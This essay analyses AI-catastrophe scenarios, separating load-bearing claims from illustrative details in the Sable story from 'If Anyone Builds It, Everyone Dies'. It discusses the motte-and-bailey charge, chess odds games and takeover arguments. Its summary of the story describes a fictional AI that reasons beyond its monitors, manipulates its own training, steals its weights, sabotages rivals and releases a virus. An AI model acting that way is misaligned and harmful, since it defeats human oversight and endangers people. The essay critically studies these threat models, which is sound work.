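# Load-bearing claims and illustrative detail in AI risk scenarios

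## What a scenario claims and what it only depicts

Some researchers and writers believe that artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to catastrophe, even the death of everyone alive. They often argue for this in the abstract, from premises about how companies train AI systems and what very capable systems would do. They also often present a *scenario*, a story of how events could unfold, with particular dates, actors and technologies. They usually offer the scenario in support of a *core thesis*, the general claim without the story's particulars. For example, a writer might support the core thesis "Advanced AI will probably kill us" with a scenario in which a certain company trains a certain system, which escapes and makes a virus.

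Critics tend to attack a scenario's details. A biologist may object that the virus would not work, or a security engineer that nobody could steal the files that way, and the writer then replies that the virus and the theft were only illustrations. Whether that reply is fair depends on what the writer was claiming, which is hard to determine from a story.

### The Sable story

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (September 2025), is a good example. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, and Soares is its president. Their thesis concerns superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. They claim that if anyone anywhere builds one with methods "remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Kraus 2025,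 *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and security site Lawfare). Part I contains the argument for this thesis, Part II is a story told over three chapters, and Part III is about what to do.

In the scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, roughly as SuperSummary's study guide outlines it, a near-future company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, a model that has something like human long-term memory, performs better the more machines it runs on, and reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. Galvanic runs it overnight on 200,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) to attack famous mathematical problems. As it works, Sable's thinking drifts into a form that the company's monitors cannot follow, and it concludes that escaping would better serve its goals. It therefore repeats certain thoughts while solving the problems,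 so that the next round of training will fix them in every later copy. Galvanic notices nothing and releases Sable to corporate customers. The copies start working together, steal the file of numbers that makes up the model, and set up an unmonitored Sable on 2,000 GPUs. Over the following months it gathers money, human helpers and access to biology labs, and sabotages rival AI projects. Then a virus it designed escapes from an institute in San Francisco. The illness feels like a light cold, but about a month later it causes twelve kinds of cancer. Humanity turns every GPU in the world over to Sable's smaller public version, which can design cures, and robots take the jobs of the dead. Three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve itself. It becomes a superintelligence, invents self-copying molecular machines, and builds so many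 fusion reactors that cooling them boils the oceans. Any remaining humans die from this or something similar.

### Four things a story can assert

Someone who tells this story might be asserting that such an outcome is possible, that it is likely, that it will happen by this route, or that it will happen by this date. These claims are easy to confuse because a narrator has to depict some route and a rough date, whether or not they believe in either. Yudkowsky and Soares try to avoid this by listing several ways Sable might have stolen its own files and several sources for its computing power, without choosing among them. They still had to choose a specific catastrophe for the story, and they chose a plague.

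A claim that something is possible is the easiest of these to support. One coherent story is enough, however improbable its steps, as long as none is impossible. The Sable virus spreads partly because a security monitor is distracted and partly because some neighbours are playing bagpipes on a dare from an AI cult. These details are improbable but not impossible, so the story can still show that such a leak is possible. A critic who finds an impossible step has refuted the demonstration, although the writer can try to replace that step. But a claim of possibility establishes little, since many awful things are possible. Kraus remarks that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high, but a small chance is already more than a bare possibility, and a writer who wants governments to halt a whole field of research has to say something about how large the chance is.

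For that, one story is nearly useless by itself. The probability of the outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the separate routes that lead to it:

P(outcome) = P(route 1) + P(route 2) + P(route 3) + …

Sable's route is one very small term in this sum, and a claim of likelihood is about the total. Supporting it requires evidence that covers the whole range of futures in which somebody builds a superintelligence, most of which will look nothing like Galvanic's. Kraus thinks the total depends on three questions: how hard alignment is (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens in the world before the first superhuman system arrives. The plot answers all three only because the story has to proceed, so Sable's goals come out wrong, its schemes work, and nobody recognizes the danger in time.

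Kraus finds that last part hard to believe. In the story, a machine can settle the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, yet there is no meaningful AI regulation, and a plague goes on for years without anyone suspecting an autonomous AI. He calls these assumptions unrealistic today and "seriously implausible" for a world with systems as strong as Sable. This objection has little force against the possibility claim, since an inattentive world is certainly possible. It is much stronger against the likelihood claim, because if real governments and companies would usually notice, then many of the futures that Yudkowsky and Soares count as lost are not lost. Their answer on the book's website, in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, is that they expect real companies to make more blunders than Galvanic, and stupider ones. That may be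 true, but it needs evidence about real companies, which the story of Galvanic cannot provide.

A claim about the route is much harder to support, because every step has to come true. If a plot has twenty steps and each is 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, which is generous, the whole plot has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A writer would also have to show why events would go this way rather than a similar way, for instance why an AI that wanted to weaken humanity would choose cancer over blackmail. Nobody seems to defend the Sable route in this sense, and according to SuperSummary, its authors present only the ending as a genuine prediction. But a route can be described in more or less detail. "An AI escapes, hides, gathers resources and then strikes" is also a route, and it is far likelier than the full Sable story, since each added detail can only lower the probability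 or leave it unchanged. A writer who disowns the route may therefore be disowning only the detailed version, or the broad outline as well.

The date needs a different kind of support: evidence about how fast AI systems are improving, how many chips companies can buy, and how soon researchers might find methods like Galvanic's. Hardly any of this bears on what a superintelligence would do once it existed. The Sable story gives no calendar year. *Why did you pick this setup?* explains that the story begins as early as the authors could make it because a story close to the present is easier to write, and that they are uncertain about the timing. The story does put three years between laboratory and superintelligence, but a reader could accept that duration and have it begin in 2060. Other scenarios leave less room to change the date. *AI 2027*, for example, is a forecast in story form with a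 year in its title.

A reader can therefore assign very different probabilities, or credences, to the four claims. Someone can consistently be certain that an AI catastrophe is possible, and give a 50% probability to it happening eventually, 10% to it happening within ten years, and almost zero to the cancer plague.

### Load-bearing claims and illustrative details

A *load-bearing claim* is one that, if false, would remove or seriously weaken the support for a stated thesis. An *illustrative detail* is one that a writer could remove or replace without weakening that support. The engineering metaphor appears in earlier planning literature from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) applies "load-bearing" to the assumptions on which a plan's success most depends.

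Some details are plainly illustrative. Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the company DeepAI instead of Galvanic, and this doesn't weaken his criticisms. For most details, however, you can't tell whether they are illustrative or load-bearing until somebody states the thesis. The near-future setting is load-bearing if the thesis is "this will happen within a decade". But the thesis Yudkowsky and Soares state is about what follows *if* anyone builds a superintelligence. The setting doesn't support that thesis, so they could set the story at another time.

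The stock example ought to be parallel scaling, the property that makes Sable cleverer the more machines it runs on. The makers of a 40-minute video version of the story took it out. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the list of changes that the video channel published, explains that their Sable runs as many separate copies, reasons in ordinary text and retrains itself, so that it looks more like a scaled-up version of present systems. They did this partly for simplicity and partly to make the point that more capable versions of existing technology "might be sufficient" for a dangerous situation. If they are right, parallel scaling is illustrative for the thesis that an AI could escape and take over. (That somebody can write the story without it is some evidence for this, but not a great deal, since one can write almost anything.)

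The Astral Codex Ten review treats the same detail, parallel scaling, as the story's "original sin". Alexander expects something more like many competing AIs that improve gradually over years, with time to catch some of them misbehaving. With parallel scaling, the story instead has a single AI go from safe to dangerous overnight. He complains that the authors seem to have invented a technology that justifies exactly where their expectations differ from those of more moderate worriers. He thinks they should argue for the technique if they consider it likely, and he questions why they included it if they don't. He has a point about the thesis that danger will arrive suddenly and in one system, because without the technique the overnight jump needs another cause.

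It is less clear whether the book's own thesis depends on a sudden jump in AI capability. *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* offers a best guess that there will be a gap between the AI that first crosses some threshold and everything before it, but says the book's argument "doesn't require" one. Kraus thinks a sharp break matters more than that, because without one, engineers could go on using each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. This disagreement over whether suddenness is load-bearing is about AI rather than storytelling, which shows that calling a detail illustrative can be a substantive claim and can be wrong.

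A replaceable detail is often an instance of something the plot cannot do without. Sable could get its files out through a corporate spy or inside a legitimate transfer, but it must get them out somehow or find another way to act unwatched. Likewise, the cancer virus could be something else, but Sable still depends on human workers to keep its data centres running at that stage, so the plot needs some means of weakening human control without shutting them down. A critic who refutes the virus has therefore refuted only a detail, and would have to show that no such means exists before the robots arrive to refute something load-bearing here, at least for any thesis about an AI that must get past this stage.

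### Three ways a detail can matter

A detail can matter even if it doesn't support the thesis. Details matter in at least three ways, and people who argue about whether a detail is "important" often have different ways in mind.

A detail in a scenario may stand for a claim that the argument needs. During training, Sable picks up habits of seeking knowledge, probing the limits of every problem and never wasting a scarce resource. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?* ties this to chapters 3 to 5 of the book, which argue that training an AI to succeed gives it drives of its own, that these will differ from what anyone intended, and that even small differences are enough for it to prefer a world without us. If AI systems do not acquire drives in this way, that would seriously weaken the book's argument as well as this scene.

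Or a detail may have shaped how the authors built the story. Galvanic takes a fair number of precautions, and the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies gives the reason in half a line: "To provide a challenge to Sable." An escape with no obstacles makes a poor story. Evidence that real companies take fewer precautions would spoil some of the plotting and leave the thesis alone. (The same company's *failure* to stop is another matter. The authors call it one of the weakest points in the story, because a sufficiently paranoid company would have shut Sable down at the first warnings.)

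Some details are there to persuade. Sable takes months to spread and years to become a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that it could have made the leap almost at once, which they consider "entirely plausible", but they chose a slower pace because a story that moved so quickly would have *felt* less plausible to readers. Details chosen this way can work, and a reviewer for the New Statesman (2025) thought the Sable chapters were the best in the book, better than the chapters of direct argument. But they can also backfire. The Astral Codex Ten review complains that every new twist, from the stolen cryptocurrency to the AI boyfriends, gives readers another chance to decide that the whole thing sounds crazy.

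When part of a story turns out to be wrong, a reader who was convinced by the story has to decide whether the thesis can be judged apart from that detail. The detail may have moved them a great deal while hardly supporting the thesis. In that case, the thesis is as well supported as before, and they should have been less convinced to begin with. But the detail may also have stood for something the argument needs. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the arguments of Part I carry their case, so someone who rejected every scene in Part II would still have to answer those arguments. Their critics suspect that the case relies partly on some of the scenes.

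## The case that the thesis stands without the details

Yudkowsky and Soares do not defend the details of the Sable story. In *Resources for Part II*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the story "isn't a prediction" and that a longer book would have explored several scenarios. They accept that any one path is very unlikely but are still confident about the ending, because they think that in many cases "the outcome is more predictable than the pathway".

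On this view, the argument is in the rest of the book, outside the story. In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they wrote the book to cover "the entire core argument" without help from the website. Quirk agrees, calling the story "not particularly load-bearing" in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a mostly favourable review. He worries that people who quibble with the story will get confused about whether they are arguing against the thesis.

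Yudkowsky and Soares think a more accurate story would have been worse, because they expect the real future to be full of messy, contingent details that would strain belief in a book. On the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, they compare this to travelling back to 1925, when most people had never driven a car or seen a refrigerator, and trying to explain social media and obesity. So they wrote something "more plausible, and thus less realistic". That is a reasonable choice for a storyteller, but it means the story's plausibility can't count as evidence for its ending, and they need some other reason to think the ending is predictable.

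### Hard calls and easy calls

In the book's introduction, "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", a hard call is a forecast that nobody can make with confidence, such as which numbers will come up in tomorrow's lottery. A forecast is an easy call when, as Yudkowsky and Soares put it on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, "almost all pathways have the same endpoint". It's an easy call that your lottery ticket will lose. Similarly, nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after it goes into hot water, but the cube will melt.

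Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and listed a dozen examples. They include forecasts that Stockfish, a very strong chess program, will beat you, that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, and that it would not dutifully serve its makers. *How* it would defeat humanity is a hard call. One easy call on the list turned out to be wrong, because Vesna Vulović survived a 1972 plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her. Yudkowsky and Soares mention her as a ray of hope.

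Some of these calls are easier than others. People know that a lottery ticket will lose because they can count the possible tickets, and that ice will melt because they have often seen it happen, but nobody has observed a superintelligence. Quirk objects that the comparison with physics hints at a "natural law" degree of confidence. The book's ending depends on two of these calls, that a superintelligence could defeat us and that it would decide to. Quirk accepts the first but is less persuaded of the second, though he still thinks nobody should build one.

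To show that the pathway doesn't matter, Yudkowsky and Soares list three other ways the story could have begun. In one, a breakthrough in long-term memory or in learning from less data produces AIs that are more generally intelligent than any before. In another, language models stop improving and people decide the hype is over, but researchers find a better algorithm after another decade of tinkering. In the third, there is no breakthrough. AI spreads gradually through the economy, and people patch its misbehaviour as they go. Things are mostly fine until an ordinary Tuesday when the AIs, acting together, are able to cut humanity out of the loop.

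This list is good evidence that the opening of the Sable story is illustrative. Somebody who thinks parallel scaling is silly can pick the Tuesday version, which doesn't need it. But the list varies only the openings, not the ending. The reason given for why patches that worked on Monday would fail on Tuesday is that the AIs are by then strong enough to win, which is the claim a sceptic would question.

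They also say that ten stories, or a hundred, might have been more convincing than one. That depends on who writes them. If the writers all agree about how strong and how hostile a superintelligence would be, their hundred stories rest on the same assumption and add little to one. An optimist could also write a hundred stories that end well.

Their better suggestion is for unpersuaded readers to write their own story, in similar detail, about how everything goes. In their experience, optimistic stories rely on an AI that is "unrealistically easy to align" or else "unrealistically powerless". The exercise is useful because it forces a critic who has been criticizing someone else's plot to commit to some claims. Someone whose happy story has AI companies fixing every bad goal in time learns that their optimism depends on alignment being fairly easy, and can then argue about that. The exercise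 doesn't settle the argument, though, because calling these AIs unrealistic assumes that chapters 4 and 6 of the book are right about alignment and about power.

### The arithmetic of pathways and endpoints

A catastrophe can be likely even if any particular story of how it happens is unlikely. A pathway of ten steps at 80% each has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The total risk of catastrophe is higher than that, because other pathways also lead to it.

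The endpoint's probability is still the sum over separate routes, but it helps to split each route into a pathway, covering everything up to the ending, and the ending itself:

P(endpoint) = Σ P(pathway) × P(endpoint given pathway)

Each term in the sum is the chance that events follow a particular pathway, multiplied by the chance that the pathway ends badly. If the chance of a bad ending is high for nearly every pathway, the total is high even if each pathway is very unlikely. This is what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by an easy call.

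Now suppose that pathways that end badly hold 95% of the total weight, and a critic shows that one of them, worth 1%, could never happen. The bad pathways then hold 94 of the remaining 99 points, so the probability of a bad ending falls only to about 94.9%. The critic would have to rule out ninety such pathways to bring it down to half. If this arithmetic describes the situation correctly, Yudkowsky and Soares have little reason to worry about objections to the bagpipes.

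But the arithmetic can't justify the 95%, because removing one pathway barely changes any starting estimate. Someone who starts at 30% and rules out one bad pathway ends up at 29/99, or 29.3%, and an optimist who starts at 5% and rules out one good pathway ends up at just under 5.1%. So the calculation is a good answer to a critic who thinks that refuting the cancer virus refutes the book, but it doesn't explain why the book is so confident in the first place.

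It also matters why a pathway fails. The sum above removes the 1% altogether, as if those events could not start. A critic will more often say that the events could happen but would end differently: the AI escapes and tries to make its virus, but fails. Then the 1% moves to the good endings, and the total is 94%. That difference is trivial for one pathway, but the critic's reason may apply to others, and pathways that all depend on one assumption will all fail if it is false. Suppose the virus fails because no AI could get that much laboratory work done without people noticing, and that forty other pathways worth 1% each need the same kind of work. If all of them now end well, the total falls from 95% to 54%.

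### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky's best-known explanation of why the pathways would have the same ending comes from chess, and he has used it since his early essays on intelligence. If he, a weak player, played Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, he couldn't predict Kasparov's moves, because anyone who could would be at least as good as Kasparov. He could still predict that he would lose. Similarly, if a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can't predict the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive at the airport.

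Yudkowsky sharpens this with a thought experiment in which he estimates, for every position, how likely Kasparov is to make each legal move. A computer then plays by picking moves at random with those probabilities. In any position, his forecast of the computer's next move is the same as his forecast of Kasparov's, yet he expects to beat the computer easily and lose to Kasparov. A move he thought unlikely is probably a blunder if the computer makes it, but if Kasparov makes it, he has probably seen something Yudkowsky missed.

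Yudkowsky finds the two opponents equally unpredictable from move to move, so he bases his forecast of the result on knowing that Kasparov wants to win and believing that he is good enough to do it. This explains why Yudkowsky and Soares don't mind being unable to name the weapon a superintelligence would use. If you could say exactly how it would beat you, it would not be much smarter than you are.

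The chess argument shows that we can predict a result without knowing the moves. It differs from the ice cube example because Kasparov wins by steering towards a win, while ice melts because nearly all arrangements of its molecules are melted ones. The AI argument also depends on steering, so anyone making it needs to explain where the AI is steering and why it can get there.

Chess has fixed rules that define winning, and both sides start with the same pieces. Ratings based on a vast record of earlier games estimate how often one player will beat another. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, gives his own rating as about 1100, which implies roughly a 1 in 500 chance against a master rated 2200 and 1 in 24,000 against Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player. No superintelligence has ever competed against humanity, so there are no past results from which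 to estimate its chances. The two sides would also start unequal, since humans have nearly all the buildings, weapons and power stations.

### Chess with missing pieces

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting an AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. He argued that there is no point in going into the details of the fight, because you can't expect to win against a superior opponent. In response, titotal wanted to know how much it matters that chess players start with equal pieces. He played Stockfish at several different odds, a traditional way of making games fairer in which the stronger player starts without some of their pieces. He estimated that in an ordinary game he would have had about one chance in 1.3 million of winning.

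| What Stockfish gave up | titotal's result |
|---|---|
| A knight | Lost every game |
| A rook | Won about 2% |
| Two bishops | Won about half |
| The queen | Won 9 of 10 |

With the extra queen, he started with 39 points of material against Stockfish's 30, by the usual piece values, and he swapped pieces whenever he could. Once the knights and bishops were gone, he had 27 points against 18. His lead had grown from 30% to 50%, and Stockfish had too few pieces left to set traps. If the smarter player always found a way to win, Stockfish would have won these games too.

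titotal notes that the real world has secrets, betrayal and new technology, all of which favour the more intelligent side. But humanity's head start could be far larger than an extra queen in chess if somebody catches the AI early, while it still needs people to supply its electricity. One commenter replied that catching it is the problem, because detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence. A head start also helps only those who know how to use it. As a child, titotal often lost to his father despite starting with an extra queen.

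Stockfish isn't designed to play without a queen, and engines that are designed for it do far better. Without their results, the evidence would count fairly heavily against the chess argument. Developers have trained versions of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero specifically for odds games. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports three matches between Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world. Nakamura lost 14 to 2 when Leela started without a knight and 9.5 to 4.5 without a rook, both in blitz, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game. In bullet, which is faster still, he could only draw a match against Leela without a queen.

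The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps to run these bots, then offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman calls Leela's starting position in these games a "resignable position". Leela still scored over 86% in the first 300 or so games, so he allowed an extra second per move. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at that speed, and several grandmasters failed to win the prize before Jeffery Xiong won it by 20 to 14.

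Leela played evenly with Nakamura at bullet without its queen, so earlier estimates of this handicap look too simple. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points, so AlphaZero, an engine rated about 3500, would play like a 1500 without its queen and lose reliably to any grandmaster. The essay's conclusion that "Superintelligence is not omnipotence" is true, but Nakamura is much stronger than a 1500 player, so the estimate doesn't fit Leela's result.

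More time helps the human. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played eight games against Leela, which started each game without a knight. He had an hour per game plus thirty seconds a move, while Leela answered almost instantly (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025). Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes Kaufman's report that Benjamin was leading 4 to 3 with one game left, so he at least tied the match. Nakamura is the stronger player and did much worse at the same odds in blitz, although they may have faced different versions of the engine. Extra time may not be enough for humans for much longer. In November 2025, 19 strong players in Jerusalem had ninety minutes each, mostly against Leela without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) uses the event to question what had been obvious for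 decades, that people would win with such a head start.

Another finding complicates the idea that intelligence is a single quantity and that whoever has more of it wins. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes how earlier versions of the odds-playing Leela improved as they examined more positions, but only up to a point, which was around 800 positions when Leela played without a queen. Beyond that, the engine began to play like the strongest ordinary engines, which are worse at odds chess. A new search method fitted to the handicap fixed much of this and added about 150 rating points against humans online.

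These games support Yudkowsky in that people have badly underestimated how large a head start a clever opponent can overcome. An AI that thinks much faster than we do would also leave us as little time to respond as a blitz player has, or less. But the games count against him too, because the result depends on the size of the head start, the time available and the quality of the weaker player. Chess players know roughly where the limits are because they have played thousands of games to find out, and the limits still keep moving. A forecast of who wins can therefore leave out the moves, but it has to include the starting position. In an AI scenario, that includes who controls the data centres, how soon anybody notices, and whether the AI still needs human workers. The Sable story has to specify all of these, so some of its details affect the outcome, unlike the bagpipes.

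### Why the pathways would converge

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need an argument, independent of any one story, that most pathways lead to the same outcome. Their institute, MIRI, has offered some. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that there is a "disjunctive character" to the claim that an AI skilled in science and engineering could quickly outperform humans. The AI would have many possible advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, and any one of them would be enough, so a critic who rules out one still has to address the others.

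Arguments of this form are strong if the items on the list are independent. Five independent ways to win, each with a 50% chance, give a 97% chance that at least one works. But if all five need the AI to stay unnoticed for a year, and that has a 50% chance, then the total can't exceed 50%, however many more such ways one adds. The step from outperforming people at science to being able to kill them all also needs further argument.

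*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* sets out the whole case as numbered premises, with no story. It argues that without breakthroughs in alignment, AGIs won't value human survival for its own sake. Those that don't will want to kill all humans if they can, because of "instrumental pressures", since control over the world is useful for almost any goal and people are in the way. Developers will soon scale such AIs up until they are able to do it. This argument can be understood without a virus or a date, so the thesis's defenders are right that it can be stated without the details. The argument includes the AI's ability to win as a premise, whereas a story can simply depict it.

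In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's reconstruction, the classic argument for AI takeover depends on that premise. It assumes that some AIs will be able to take over the world very easily, with a very high chance of success, and by a very wide variety of methods. Carlsmith points out that this assumption weakens several reasons an AI might have for not trying. An AI might be averse to lying or killing, but if there are enough ways to take over, it can find one that its aversions don't rule out. It might fear the consequences of failing, but if success is practically certain, it has almost nothing to fear. And if taking over is very easy, even a slight benefit is a sufficient motive.

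He illustrates the last point with a stock example, an AI that wants to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has done so. This makes sense only if takeover carries almost no risk. Suppose the AI is already 99.9% sure that its paperclip exists, and that a takeover attempt has a 1% chance of failing and getting the paperclip destroyed. The attempt would leave it at most 99% sure of having a paperclip, so it would do better not to try.

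Under a weaker assumption about an AI's power, the details of its motives matter a great deal. If it could take over only by hacking data centres or deceiving people, training that instils even a rough aversion to those things might be enough to stop it. If the attempt is risky, an AI with strange goals might prefer to sell its labour and buy what it wants. That would be a happy story, at least for a while, in which the AI is neither well aligned nor powerless, and it has neither of the faults that Yudkowsky and Soares find in optimistic stories. They could reply that a later and stronger AI would not have to settle for trade. Carlsmith agrees that the situation would be extremely scary if the strong assumption were true, and he suspects that many sceptics don't believe AIs will be that capable. But he thinks the weaker systems that come first could help people make the later ones safe.

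The thesis therefore depends on the assumption that takeover would be easy by many routes, not on the virus or the stolen files. The book argues for this assumption in the chapter "We'd Lose", which, as Quirk describes it, compares humanity to the Aztecs facing guns and suggests that a superintelligence would use technology that we didn't know was possible. That is a serious reason to expect a mature superintelligence to have many ways to win, but a weaker reason to expect the same of Sable in its first months, when it has to hide, recruit human helpers and use other people's laboratories. A critic who says that Sable would get caught in those months is challenging the assumption of easy takeover, and not just a detail of the story, if most AIs in Sable's position would also get caught.

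## The charge that retreating to the abstract claim is a motte-and-bailey

If a critic shows that Sable's virus would not work, a defender of the thesis can answer that a smarter system would find some other way. Some critics find this too convenient and suspect that the writer used a dramatic story to win belief in near-certain doom, then dropped the story when somebody checked it but kept the belief. This is usually called a *motte-and-bailey*, which means retreating from a bold claim to one that is easier to defend when challenged, then returning to the bold claim.

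### Shackel's castle

In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named the manoeuvre after a kind of medieval castle. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, and the bailey is the pleasant land around it, enclosed by a ditch. The ditch will stop a few raiders but not a serious attack, so when one comes, everybody withdraws to the tower, which is dark and damp but very hard to capture. They return to the land once the attackers give up. In an argument, the bailey is the claim somebody wants to hold, and the motte is the duller claim they can defend.

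Shackel was criticizing postmodernist writers such as Michel Foucault, who wrote that truth "is already power", and also that readers should understand "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Shackel replaces "truth" with this definition throughout Foucault's passage. The result is some mundane remarks about institutions, which are easy to defend but are no longer about truth. He calls the simplest version of the trick a Troll's Truism, an ambiguous sentence that is trivial and true on one reading but exciting and false on another.

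In a later post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, Shackel explains that a motte-and-bailey is strictly a doctrine, although many people call it a fallacy. A fallacy is an invalid argument, whereas a doctrine is a body of claims, in this case some attractive (the bailey) and others defensible (the motte). People commit the fallacy when they argue "Motte, therefore Bailey", offering the reasons for the defensible claim as if they supported the attractive one. So if one person asserts the attractive claim and another argues for the defensible one, neither has made a bad argument. But if both say they hold the same doctrine, Shackel thinks critics can still fault them, because the second person is protecting the first from criticism.

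Scott Alexander popularised the term on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) gives six examples, the last of which is about AI. It describes people who predict a "singularity" with certainty and, if challenged, say they only mean a time when technology is too strange to imagine. The rest of the time they use the word for an intelligence explosion, a specific scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself, which needs far more evidence.

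Alexander also describes the mirror image, weak-manning, in which a critic attacks the worst version of a view that anyone holds and ignores the better ones. People who know both terms can easily reach a stalemate. A defender of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can say that anyone who attacks the bagpipes is weak-manning the book, and the critic can answer that anyone who points to Part I is retreating to the motte. Alexander advises people to drop the disputed word and state the exact proposition they are discussing. He thinks that if they have even slight difficulty working out who is guilty of what, their discussion went wrong several steps earlier.

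### The charge against AI scenarios

Applied to a story like Sable's, the charge has four steps:

1. A writer tells a vivid story, and readers come away believing that a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone.
2. A biologist explains why the virus in the story could not work.
3. The writer replies that the virus was only an illustration and that a smarter system would find some way. The biologist can't rule out every way, and gives up.
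4. The writer goes on telling people that a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone.

The biologist has conceded only that there might be some way. The writer's conclusion needs much more, for instance that the AI would want to kill us and would find the way before anybody stopped it. The phrase "it would find some way" hides this gap because it works as a Troll's Truism. It can mean, modestly, that there is something a vastly cleverer system could do to defeat us, or, boldly, that any such system would discover how from wherever it actually started, and would succeed.

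Readers who were persuaded partly by the virus may also have been too confident to begin with, since people are bad at judging how likely a detailed story is. Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, makes this point about a different scenario, citing the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky's "Linda" problem. Many people think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

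A commenter makes this charge explicitly in *AI Doomerism in 1879*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong about a chapter by the novelist George Eliot. Eliot's narrator, Theophrastus, imagines machines that repair and reproduce themselves until they "drive men altogether out of the field". The commenter thought the chapter's age was awkward for people who worry about AI today, because if Eliot could foresee the danger in 1879, the reasons for expecting it can't depend much on how modern AI works. The commenter also argued that it takes little evidence to claim that advanced AI could be dangerous, as one could also say of aliens or large-scale human cloning, but a lot to claim that AI will probably destroy us, and accused people of a motte-and-bailey for conflating the two claims.

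Other participants disagreed. One replied that Leonardo da Vinci believed in flying machines without understanding aerodynamics, but that this hardly shows the Wright brothers' confidence had nothing to do with technical details. On this view, people can start with a rough probability based on simple considerations and then revise it using technical evidence. One participant thought that arguments a Victorian could have understood might justify a probability of doom above 5%, but not above 50%, and definitely not above 90%.

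There are positions between "could be dangerous" and "will almost certainly kill us". Someone who consistently puts the risk at 10% is making a substantial claim without being evasive. A participant also asked the commenter for specific people and statements. Elsewhere, the commenter quoted the announcement of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which says without hedging that everyone will die. That is a bold claim by named people, but the quotation doesn't show either of them retreating from it.

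Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, object to detailed scenarios for a different reason. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, because organisations and laws adapt slowly. People from the *AI 2027* project often ask them what the world will look like in 2027. When they answer that it will look much like 2025, the questioners ask about 2035 or 2045 and treat the lack of a concrete story as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that writing such stories is "only a meaningful activity" for someone who already shares the other side's worldview. They think human and political choices could lead to radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*.

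If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a scenario can't do much to settle the dispute, because readers will judge its probability by the assumptions they already hold. A reader who thinks that capabilities drive everything will treat the story as a rough forecast, and a reader who thinks that institutions matter more will treat it as one possibility among thousands. Their argument isn't an accusation of bad faith, and it doesn't excuse critics from making definite claims about the future, though it does give them a reason to make those claims in some form other than a story.

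### When the charge is fair

Calling something a motte-and-bailey is an accusation of cheating, so the charge should apply only if the same person makes both claims, falls back on a weaker claim than the one they started with, and then returns to the bold claim without having given any new support for it.

In debates about AI, critics can easily attribute a claim to the wrong person, because people with very different views all get called doomers. Somebody who gives catastrophe a 5% probability isn't answerable for Yudkowsky's confidence. Shackel's point about shared doctrines slightly loosens the requirement that the same person make both claims, but only for people who have declared that they hold the same doctrine, and a vague worry that AI could go badly is hardly a doctrine. It is usually fairer to name one writer and quote that writer making both claims.

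One can check whether the claim has shifted by comparing the two statements. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the Sable story is not a prediction, so they aren't shifting when they decline to defend the virus. However, Shackel wouldn't accept an advance disclaimer as a complete defence. Foucault also published his redefinition of "truth" alongside his bold remarks, and Shackel argues that Foucault still meant readers to take him as offering a theory of truth, and included the redefinition so that he could retreat to it when challenged.

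Whether the charge holds therefore depends on what the writer wants readers to believe. Yudkowsky and Soares don't seem to want anyone to believe in the cancer virus, but they do want readers to feel that humanity could lose to something like Sable. They slowed down its rise to make it feel plausible, so they can't treat the story's persuasive effect as an accident. That gives readers a reason to discount what they felt while reading, but it isn't enough to support a charge of motte-and-bailey.

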